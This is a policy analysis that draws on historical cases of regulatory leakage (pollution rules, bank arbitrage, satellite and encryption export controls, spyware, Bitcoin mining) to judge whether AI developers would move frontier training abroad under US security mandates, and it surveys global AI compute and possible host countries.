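The heaviest polluters often respond least to costlier rules, though they should have the strongest reason to leave. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) examined 382 American industries between 1978 and 1992 to find out why. Across all of them, a 10 per cent rise in pollution costs went with a rise of only about 0.4 per cent in net imports, which could easily have been chance.

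They then sorted industries by how hard they are to move, using three measures: the cost of shipping the product, the value of plant buildings and structures relative to sales, and how tightly the industry clusters in a few places. In industries that were easy to move on all three measures, a 10 per cent rise in costs went with a 3.2 per cent rise in net imports. In those that were hard to move, net imports rose 0.4 per cent.

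Plant costs explained most of the difference. Cement, flat glass and pulp mills were among the industries with the most capital tied up in buildings, and book publishing and motorcycle makers were among those with the least. Shipping costs mattered when the economists considered them alone, but not clearly once they included plant costs. Clustering had no reliable effect either way. This weakens the argument that location rents hold AI developers in Silicon Valley, but the measure is crude because it counts an industry as clustered whether its companies benefit from being near each other or simply all need the same local resource.

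Ederington and colleagues found that industries with high pollution control costs reacted less, if anything, to further increases than other industries did. The difference disappeared once they allowed for how hard each industry is to move, because the heavy polluters were mostly the ones with expensive, immovable plants. The result is evidence against the explanation many economists had given for the weak early findings, that pollution control, which averaged about 1 per cent of the cost of materials, is too small an expense to matter.

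A bigger cost increase still shifts more production within any one industry. But a rule that costs a pulp mill 5 per cent of its value added may move less production than one that costs a toymaker 1 per cent.

The studies disagree about where the activity went. Ederington and colleagues found an effect on trade with countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, but none on trade within it, while Levinson and Taylor found a substantial effect on trade with Canada. Hanna found no disproportionate shift towards poor countries. The results may differ partly because Hanna looked at investment by multinationals and the others looked at trade by all companies. Even for non-OECD countries, a 10 per cent cost increase raised net imports by only about 2 per cent.

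### Europe's carbon market

Since 2005, the European Union has charged power stations and heavy industry for their carbon emissions by requiring a tradable allowance for each tonne. Opponents warned that steel and cement production, and its emissions, would move to countries without a carbon price. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of this in European manufacturers' trade.

That is a weaker test than it seems. Allowances were cheap for much of the market's first decade, and governments gave them free to the industries most exposed to foreign competition, so the rules gave those industries little reason to move. The result supports such compensation more than it supports the idea that companies would have stayed at any price.

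European governments later chose another remedy, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and several other products, which began to apply in January 2026. A producer who moves out of Europe and sells back into it still faces the charge. In the inequality, this raises f for anyone who depends on European customers.

### Banks and lighter rules

Finance is far more mobile than industries that depend on heavy plant. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found strong evidence that banks had transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging business across countries so that a lighter rule applies. In the paper's data, which cover banks from 26 countries and borrowers in 120, foreign claims rose from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to almost $34 trillion in 2007, though lighter rules explain only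 part of that growth.

Banks sent more money to places with lighter rules, but this link was much stronger where the recipient was a developed country that protected property and the rights of creditors. Banks want to escape some rules but need others, such as those that let courts make a borrower pay. An AI developer would have a similar problem, since it needs a country that honours contracts for chips and power and does not seize its model weights.

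Ichiue noted in a presentation on the retreat of international banking that the data behind this research stop in 2007 or 2008, before governments rewrote bank rules in response to the financial crisis. Stricter rules may also lead banks to do less business abroad, which would offset some of the arbitrage.

Banks also gained access to lighter rules by buying banks abroad, which did not require moving their headquarters. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the countries where they bought. It is less clear whether this harms anyone, and Karolyi has argued that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern.

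Activity can also escape a rule without leaving the country. Before the financial crisis, British regulators gave each bank its own minimum level of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and changed that minimum over time. The rule covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches, which are legally part of the parent company and answer to regulators in its home country. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that banks under the rule lent less when their minimums rose, and that foreign branches lent more, making up for about a third of the lost lending.

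The banking rule lost a third of its effect to competitors that did not have to meet it, without any bank having to relocate. An American security mandate would have the same weakness if foreign developers could sell to American customers without meeting it. If it lost the same share, two-thirds of its effect would remain, but there is no particular reason to expect the shares to match. A company can change AI suppliers in an afternoon, which could make the loss larger, but it may refuse to send its data to a Chinese supplier, which could make the loss smaller.

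### Listings and swaps

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It made companies with shares listed in the United States test their internal financial controls, and much of the cost was the same for a small company as for a large one. New York then attracted fewer new foreign listings while London attracted more, and many bankers and politicians blamed the Act.

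Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009) attributed most of the decline in New York's foreign listings to a shortage of the kinds of company that had usually sought them, rather than to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They also found that investors continued to pay a premium for the shares of foreign companies listed in New York, but not for those listed in London. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) found that the act had a narrow effect. Large foreign companies chose between New York and London's main market much as before, but small ones became less likely to choose Nasdaq over AIM, London's lightly regulated junior market.

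Company size can reconcile the two studies. The New York premium is a location rent that was worth more to a big company than the audits cost, but the audits could cost a small company more than the premium. Under the AI bills with spending thresholds, developers just above a threshold most resemble those small companies.

American banks avoided some of the rules that followed the 2008 crisis even more cheaply. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 regulated swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most swaps, issued guidance that extended many of its rules to a bank's foreign affiliates if the American parent guaranteed their trades. Several large banks then removed the guarantees from contracts booked through London affiliates. Those swaps fell outside many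 of the American rules, such as the duty to trade on open electronic platforms. The traders could stay in New York, since only the legal entity named on the contract had changed.

In November 2013 the commission's staff tried to close part of the gap by applying some of the rules to trades arranged by people in the United States. The industry objected, and the staff repeatedly postponed the requirement. A rule that depends on which subsidiary owns an AI model or signs the contract for its storage could leave a similar gap. Companies will change whatever a rule depends on if that is cheap, and changing the subsidiary costs much less than changing a workforce or a building.

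### How closely AI developers resemble these companies

Four features help explain which companies moved: how easily a company could move its assets, how large the cost was compared with its profits, how much it earned from its location, and whether the rule was tied to a place the company could leave. The evidence is strongest for ease of movement among factories, and cost has a weaker effect than most people assume.

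Some parts of frontier AI are easier to move than others. A finished data centre, with its power connection and cooling, is hard to move, like a pulp mill. But the product reaches customers over a network at almost no cost, so by transport cost AI is more mobile than any industry in the manufacturing data. Developers also rent much of their compute and can rent the next batch abroad, much as the multinationals Hanna studied expanded at foreign plants they already had. Model weights are even easier to move, so the asset that matters most to the government is also the most mobile, whereas in the pollution case it was often the least mobile.

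The cost of a moderate mandate would be medium by historical standards. The earlier rough estimate of $2.3 billion a year for a company of Anthropic's size is about 3.4 per cent of its revenue at the latest rate. In Levinson and Taylor's twenty hardest-hit sectors, pollution costs rose by 2.7 per cent of value added, and net imports rose as a result by about 2.5 per cent of the value of the sectors' shipments. If AI responded in the same way, the United States would lose a few per cent of its frontier training. The comparison is loose because an AI company buys so much compute from others that its value added is well below its revenue, so the cost is a larger share of value added than of revenue. The cost cannot yet be compared with profits because Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter.

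The studies offer almost no guidance on the strictest mandates. Pollution control rarely cost more than a few per cent of value added, and the most expensive sector, which refines metals such as copper and aluminium, averaged 11.8 per cent. Nobody has observed how an industry responds to costs on the scale of the hypothetical $14 billion break-even, and there is no reason to think the response would grow linearly with cost.

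Developers benefit more from their location than most manufacturers do, which should make them less likely to move. The New York listing premium is the best parallel, because companies paid for the audits to get the benefits of listing there. Houston and colleagues' finding about property and creditor rights also supports this view because it rules out many of the countries with the lightest rules. However, Ederington and colleagues found no reliable effect of clustering on how industries responded. Manufacturing clusters of the 1980s may be a poor guide to AI development, which depends on a few thousand researchers, but the finding is a reason not to treat Silicon Valley's pull as proven.

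Whether a developer can avoid a rule by moving depends on how the rule is drafted. A duty to guard data centres on American soil is tied to place, as the Clean Air Act is, so a developer could avoid it by training elsewhere. A review before release can cover every model sold in the country, including those trained abroad, much as Europe's carbon charge covers imports. A duty that applies to a company and all its affiliates is harder to escape than the swap rules were, although a developer might still transfer a model to a partner it does not own. Rules about which foreigners may work in a laboratory are tied to the place of work, so a developer could easily avoid them by opening an office overseas.

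There are also reasons to doubt the whole comparison with AI. The factory studies estimate averages over hundreds of industries or thousands of companies, but perhaps half a dozen American companies train models at the frontier. If one of them left, a fifth of the industry might go at once, and an average response of 2 or 3 per cent would not help predict that. The companies Hanna studied also adjusted over years. A paper mill lost little by waiting five years to expand in Brazil, but an AI developer can lose its lead within months.

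The US government also has stronger reasons to stop a company from taking frontier model weights abroad than it had to stop a tyre maker from expanding in Mexico, and the tyres could be imported back into the US. The rate at which factories left therefore probably overstates how often AI developers would leave openly, though it may understate transfers that nobody has to announce, such as a training run on rented chips overseas.

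## Satellites, encryption, hacking tools and Bitcoin mining under earlier controls

Governments have restricted some technologies because of what foreigners, criminals or their own citizens might do with them. This is closer to the reason for securing AI models than the reasons for pollution and banking rules were. Four such cases show what happened to the companies affected. The evidence is best for American satellites, where the government surveyed the industry twice, and weakest for Israeli hacking tools, where it consists mostly of press reports.

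### American satellites

The State Department licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from ITAR to the Commerce Department's less strict export controls. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed the accident with Chinese engineers. The Defense Department concluded that the American engineers had very likely led China to the fault in its rocket. Congress put commercial satellites and their parts back under ITAR, effective March 1999.

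An American company then needed the State Department's agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign buyer. The average wait for that agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). European manufacturers took advantage of the controls. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space became the first to market "ITAR-free" satellites, supposedly built without controlled American parts, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020). The Space Review reports that after 1999 Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American export rules and ordered from European and Israeli suppliers instead.

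Few American space companies moved work abroad because of export controls. *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, received replies from 3,780 organisations, of which 995 used the export control system for space products. Only 19 said the controls had led them to move production or research abroad. Hoffner's table from the same survey gives 23, probably because it includes organisations outside the 995. By contrast, 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors, and 336 had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR.

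Most of the 19 had set up a separate foreign plant for foreign customers and kept their American operations. One very large company described "a full production capability in France to handle all non-U.S. business". Others stayed in the United States but licensed their designs to European or Japanese firms.

The Air Force laboratory's survey explains why so few companies went further. Foreign sales made up 6 to 10.5 per cent of the industry's revenue from 2003 to 2006, and domestic defence work made up over a third in 2006. A company that left would have risked most of its business to improve its foreign sales, a small part of the total.

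The 202 companies and business units in that survey blamed ITAR licensing for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales over the four years, or about $588 million a year. This was about 1 per cent of the industry's total revenue but, by Hoffner's calculation, 17 per cent of its foreign sales. Complying with export controls cost the industry about $49 million a year, a twelfth of the lost sales. The government refused about 1 per cent of applications, so the losses came mainly from delay.

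Compliance cost small suppliers in the lowest tier of the supply chain between 6 and 8 per cent of their foreign sales, compared with about 1 per cent for prime contractors.

In the 2014 survey, companies put their lost sales for 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion, or $247 million to $500 million a year. The two surveys covered different groups of companies, so the lower figure does not prove that the damage was shrinking. Both rely on companies that wanted looser rules. Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* reports the Aerospace Industries Association's lobbying claim of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, a yearly rate more than three times that in the Air Force laboratory's survey.

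#### How much of the lost market share was due to the rule

American manufacturers earned 63 per cent of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 1996–98, 52 per cent in 1999–2001 and 42 per cent in 2002–06. Europe's share of the commercial communications satellites launched rose from 9 per cent in 1994–98 to 23 per cent in 2002–06. Many people in Washington took this as proof that ITAR had caused the shift.

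Hoffner argues that the rule change came too late to explain much of the first drop. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the customer ordered it, so most satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were on order before the rule changed. The technology bubble also burst in those years, and the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. European governments had their own reasons to build up a space industry, including jobs and security.

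Hoffner also points out that the American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. By then Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's business, had dropped its ITAR-free range. Its most profitable model turned out to have contained controlled American parts.

The recovery is good evidence against permanent damage, but it is not decisive, because the revenue figures include government satellites. Pentagon orders could raise the American share even if no foreign customers came back. Among commercial communications satellites in high, fixed orbits, where demand is steadier, the American share fell from 72 to 62 per cent between 1994–98 and 2002–06. Ten points is probably a fairer upper estimate of the rule's effect over that period than the 21 points in the revenue figures.

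In 2013 Congress allowed the government to loosen the rule, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, more than 15 years after they had left it. The ban on sales to China stayed in place. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible, but notes that it also kept American companies out of the main market for ITAR-free satellites.

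### Encryption software

Until late 1996, the State Department also treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell any encryption product at home but could easily export only those with short keys, typically 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on research computers. The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996 and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the government to recover keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

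The rules also barred Americans from giving foreigners technical help to build stronger products, so companies could not simply send their engineers abroad. Some bought or hired foreign teams instead. In 1997 Sun Microsystems said it would sell encryption software made by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake. Network Associates, which owned the encryption program PGP, announced in 1998 that its Dutch subsidiary would sell a version that a Swiss company had built from published source code. PGP's code had left the United States legally in printed books, which the controls did not cover. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 around two local programmers who had written a widely used encryption library.

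All three parent companies kept their headquarters in the United States. They placed the writing and sale of one component abroad, which required only a few programmers.

Foreign competitors also had time to grow while the United States restricted encryption exports. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, up 22 per cent in about 18 months. At least 167 used strong encryption. The count does not show how many would have existed without the American controls, since European banks and governments wanted encryption anyway. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, estimated in 1996 that the controls cost companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales.

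The Commerce Department gave up most of its restrictions on encryption exports in January 2000. Companies could then export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single government review. The department did this partly because encryption was available abroad, but companies and civil liberties groups had also lobbied hard, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the controls violated a programmer's right to free speech. The American software industry still led the world, which suggests that a few years of leakage had done little lasting harm. But strong encryption was by then on sale in dozens of countries, which undermined the controls' security purpose.

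### Israeli hacking tools

Israel's defence ministry licenses exports of spyware and other tools for breaking into phones and computers. It loosened its procedures in 2019. In July 2021 a group of newspapers reported that governments had used Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and politicians. That November the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries where companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco were among those removed.

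Earlier the same month, the United States had put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on a trade blacklist that restricted their access to American technology, so the effect of the Israeli rule is hard to separate from that of the blacklist. NSO laid off about 100 of its 700 staff in 2022 and said it would concentrate on NATO countries. QuaDream, a smaller rival, reportedly closed in 2023 after researchers exposed its spyware.

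The closures left experienced people looking for work. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz and the technology site TechCrunch reported around the end of 2024 that Israeli specialists in finding software flaws had settled in Barcelona, some by way of Singapore, and that several hacking-tool start-ups had formed there. People in the trade mentioned the export rules, but also the weather, the cost of living and Spanish tax breaks.

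Nobody has published a count of how many people or sales left Israel, and some of the movement happened before the list shrank. Intellexa, a group led by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, was already working from Cyprus and Greece by then. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped 435 companies, investors and individuals connected to the spyware trade in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023, and described vendors that repeatedly changed names and jurisdictions. A new rule may only affect where such companies move next.

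The ministry does not publish its list, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has quietly relaxed the rule. By the time of the Barcelona reports, it had not announced a general return to the old rule. NSO stayed in Israel, and when American investors bought it in 2025, it said its headquarters and main operations would remain there under the ministry's supervision.

### Bitcoin mining in China

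Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to process transactions in exchange for new coins. The network's total computing power, called its hashrate, is measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. China's government ordered mining to stop in May and June 2021, for reasons that included financial risk and energy use.

The best data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at Cambridge University, which estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet locations of miners in a few large mining pools. The table takes the Centre's American figure for September 2021 from TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022) and its other figures from the Centre's own publications.

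| Month | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling long before the ban, as Cambridge Judge Business School emphasised when it released the earlier figures. If the Chinese and American shares had kept changing at the pace of the previous 19 months, China's would have reached about 32 per cent by January 2022 and America's about 23 per cent. By this crude method, the ban probably accounts for about 11 points of China's fall and 15 of America's gain, much less than the raw change between April and August.

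The physical shift was still fast. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 and was back to 194 by 21 December, almost its level before China's ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). US capacity rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 the following January. Some of this was new American equipment, but many Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad.

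Kazakhstan's share of global Bitcoin hash power rose from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent between April and August, according to Cambridge data reported in Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why*. Power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted mining that winter, the government raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners, and Kazakhstan's share fell to 13.2 per cent. Russia's share also fell. Miners who had left China because of its government had good reason to consider the electricity supply and politics of the countries they moved to.

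#### What stayed in secret

The estimate of zero for July and August is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge itself doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity within a month, and thinks it more likely that many never stopped mining and used foreign servers to disguise their location.

The Cambridge figures support this. They imply that capacity outside China fell by about 14 exahashes between August and September, just as 30 exahashes reappeared inside China. Mines in other countries had no reason to shut down on that scale. The most likely explanation is that machines that seemed to be abroad in August had been in China all along.

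In January 2022 China had about 40 exahashes per second of Bitcoin mining power. If the network was about as large in April 2021 as in January 2021, China had about 69 in April 2021, so more than half its former computing power was running despite the ban. The exact fraction is uncertain because the mining pools behind these estimates cover only about a third of the network, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's notes on method.

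Bitcoin mining continued in China even though the ban remained in place. Hashrate Index, an industry data firm that uses its own methods, estimated in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that China had 14.1 per cent of the network's hashrate in the last quarter of 2025, or about 145 exahashes per second. That hashrate is roughly double the estimate for April 2021, although newer machines do far more work per unit of electricity.

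### Which case is closest to AI

| Case | What left | What mostly stayed | How fast | Rule reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American satellites | Foreign customers, and a few plants | Companies, plants and staff | Over several years | Largely, after 15 years, but not for China |
| American encryption | The writing and sale of some products | Headquarters and most staff | Two to four years | Largely, in 2000 |
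| Israeli hacking tools | Some specialists and new companies | The best-known vendor | Two to three years | No announced reversal |
| Chinese Bitcoin mining | Machines | Perhaps half the computing power, in secret | Months | No |

Bitcoin mining uses the equipment most similar to that used in frontier AI training, but satellite manufacturing is the most similar business. A few large companies made satellites in expensive facilities with scarce engineers, and the US government feared that their work would help China's military. These companies could keep operating at home if they accepted the cost of complying with the controls, whereas Chinese miners faced an outright ban. The satellite controls shifted business mainly to foreign rivals, and very few companies relocated.

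The satellite comparison may understate an AI developer's incentive to leave. ITAR made it harder to sell satellites abroad, so a company could solve the problem with a small foreign plant and leave the rest of its business unchanged. A security mandate on model weights would affect a developer's work at home, including work for American customers, so more of the business would gain from a move. AI developers also depend less on government orders than satellite makers did, and foreign rivals could gain market share much faster than they did in satellites, which buyers order years ahead.

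Bitcoin mining is a better guide to how quickly chips can cross borders than to how quickly AI training can move. Each mining machine works almost independently and needs only a modest internet connection, so an owner can put a few hundred in a shed beside a small power station. Training a frontier model normally takes many thousands of chips working closely together, which makes it much harder to move quickly or hide. China also had no objection to the machines leaving, whereas the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and would be very unlikely to let a frontier developer freely take its hardware abroad.

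Of these technologies, encryption software most resembles model weights, since both are files that anyone can copy. Once strong encryption code existed abroad, no American rule could recall it, and the same would be true of stolen or exported weights. But foreign programmers could write good encryption from published mathematics, while a foreign team that wants a frontier model without copying one must pay to train it, however gifted its programmers are.

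The hacking-tool trade is a more useful comparison for individual researchers and founders. Its specialists could leave because most of what they needed was their own knowledge, and a few of them were enough to form a viable company. An AI researcher who left would still need an employer with enough compute to train a frontier model.

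## Where the computing power is and whether training can move

A developer that moved its training abroad would need compute there, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its tracker, *Geopolitics of AI*, shows that 72 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent in 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures.

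The Chinese figure is the least certain. China received 18 per cent of AI chips by number, but many of those chips are weak. An older Epoch AI count of known chip clusters, from May 2025, put China at 15 per cent and the United States at about three-quarters. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This is close to the share of chips located in the United States, but only by coincidence, because the five companies run data centres on several continents and other owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI, also keep chips in the United States.

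Many frontier developers rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, so they can choose only from sites their providers have built. But the top developers Epoch AI studied do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a developer could begin training abroad by renting capacity that a cloud company now rents to someone else.

More than one country's law can apply to the same training run. If Anthropic trained a model on Amazon's chips in Bahrain, Bahrain's police could enter the data center, American regulators could give orders to both companies, and American export law would still cover the chips.

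Existing chips matter less than future ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chips sold over the next two years will make up roughly 84 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028.

### What a training site needs

Chips are the scarcest input. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production had become a binding limit on how fast anyone can build AI compute, because new factories take years. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A foreign government can't make up for this shortage with land or cheap power. Its site needs chips that would otherwise go elsewhere, and the American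 government licenses many of those sales.

Getting power to a new data center takes from months to several years. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, though the country is still among the fastest in the world to supply power. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. xAI did this in Memphis in 2024 and says it had 100,000 chips running after 122 days, in an existing factory and partly on portable gas turbines. Few countries have the spare gas, empty buildings and tolerant regulators to repeat that, and buyers of large permanent turbines now wait years for delivery.

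Cooling equipment and the fast links that let thousands of chips work as one machine usually take months to install, so they rarely determine where a site goes. Operators are harder to find because hardly any companies outside the United States and China have run a cluster of this size. Most hosts would therefore need an American cloud company to run theirs.

Industry estimates put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, including chips, at roughly $40 billion to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest American cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Outside China, only the Gulf states' investment funds could pay for several one-gigawatt sites without those companies.

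### Why training can happen far from users

Brookings points out that inference, the computing that answers users' questions, is faster and uses less bandwidth when it happens near users. Training doesn't need to be near users, because the company sends in data, waits weeks or months, and gets back a file containing the trained model. Training, research and internal use make up an estimated two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill, and most of that work could in principle be done far from users, for example in northern Norway.

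Some inference could go there too, because an extra tenth of a second of network delay is negligible when a model works on a task for ten minutes.

Because training doesn't need to be near users, developers can also more easily stay in the country. A developer that can't get power in Virginia can train in Wyoming and keep its American contracts and access to American courts. Inference does need to be near users, and it already puts model weights in data centers abroad because a company has to copy a model to every site that serves it. A security rule aimed only at foreign training sites would miss those copies.

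### The likely hosts

The Gulf has the strongest offer for AI developers. Brookings lists cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth already invested in AI infrastructure. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier data centres, and OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Together, the two allotments equal perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the global stock reported by Stanford HAI. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) sees the security standards behind the authorisations as a way to draw other countries towards American technology.

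The war with Iran has since weakened the case for building AI data centres in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centre facilities in the region. The strikes caused structural damage and power cuts, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. In August Brookings still treated the Emirati and Saudi projects as uncertain.

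The rich democracies are safer but have less to offer. Norway has cheap hydropower and a cold climate, and OpenAI announced a site there in July 2025 with a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. The company's British project, announced that September, was to start with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps grow to 31,000. Such projects are often delayed or scaled back, and Britain's industrial electricity prices are among the highest in the developed world. Canada has hydropower and a long border with the United States, but since 2023 Quebec's government has had to approve each new connection above 5 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what a frontier site draws. Japan imports most of its fuel. In Epoch AI's 2025 count, Germany, Japan and France, long strong in supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI.

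According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Malaysia was on track in early 2025 to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. Of the south-east Asian hosts, it is the most developed and has the clearest smuggling problem. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* reports that Malaysia introduced a licensing system for advanced American chips in July 2025, and describes its government as trying to do business with both the United States and China. A developer worried about tightening American rules would therefore face uncertainty in putting a multi-billion-dollar cluster there.

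Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will hold about 15 per cent of global AI compute, Europe about 5 per cent, and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11 per cent. That leaves the United States with a little under 70 per cent.

### What Brookings says about going abroad

According to Brookings, American companies look overseas because power, permits, equipment and skilled builders are slow to obtain at home, and because some communities oppose construction. Foreign governments add subsidies and faster approvals. Harithas (2025) of CSIS likewise expects cloud companies to build where power is cheap and hurdles are low, rather than follow national security priorities. Neither source lists security regulation as a cause. Because no American rule of that kind was in force, this is only weak evidence that such regulation would never matter, but it does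 mean that the overseas building of 2025 and 2026 has other explanations.

Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, sets out four risks.

- Spies or insiders could steal weights, sabotage equipment or tamper with a model. Brookings thinks this is worst at sites that develop frontier models, because so much value sits in one building.
- The host's laws apply. Even a close ally may have powers to compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
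- The United States could become dependent on the host, which could use the site as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwanese chip factories, though it calls the analogy imperfect.
- An enemy could attack the site. Underground construction and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated drone attacks.

Part of the harm from these risks would fall on the public, so a developer that considered only its own losses would underweight them. But a company that loses its weights or its cluster also loses a great deal, and insurers and lenders will charge more to cover the risk of drone attacks. High security may also cost more abroad, because RAND's level 5 calls for help from government security agencies, and American agencies can't operate as freely in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. If an American standard still applied to the company overseas,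 compliance could cost more there than at home, which would make f greater than 1 in the earlier inequality.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which extended export controls to model weights, would also have limited this kind of expansion directly. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, could buy advanced chips freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban. All other countries, including the Gulf states and Malaysia, faced caps and security conditions.

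The rule also set limits for American cloud companies that wanted blanket permission to build in middle-tier countries. They had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries.

The rule would have stopped a company from keeping more than half of its computing power abroad, but it left ample room for ordinary expansion there. A company with 72 units of compute in the United States and 28 abroad, the same split as the world's new compute since 2022, could have added 44 units overseas and none at home before reaching the limit. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, noted that most existing and planned capacity was already in top-tier countries, mainly the United States, and expected the rule to shift chips towards large American cloud companies operating overseas.

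Critics focused on the middle tier. CSIS argued that the rule would push countries such as India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia towards Chinese suppliers and open models. Rhodium Group thought that some of the ratios defied market logic and could soon be obsolete. The Trump administration dropped the rule in the same week that it made its agreements with the Gulf states. Companies had not yet had to comply, so nobody knows how they would have responded. The rule showed that an administration believed it could use control over chips to tell American companies how to divide their data centres between countries.

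### Limits on building at home

The main pressure on American sites in late 2026 comes from voters and power grids. On 3 August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, stopped new data centres from connecting to the state grid and ordered an audit of pending projects, according to La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026). He later temporarily suspended air quality permits for data centres. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to go further with an immediate moratorium until the legislature passed protections for residents. A quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in Texas, according to a CNN report cited in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026).

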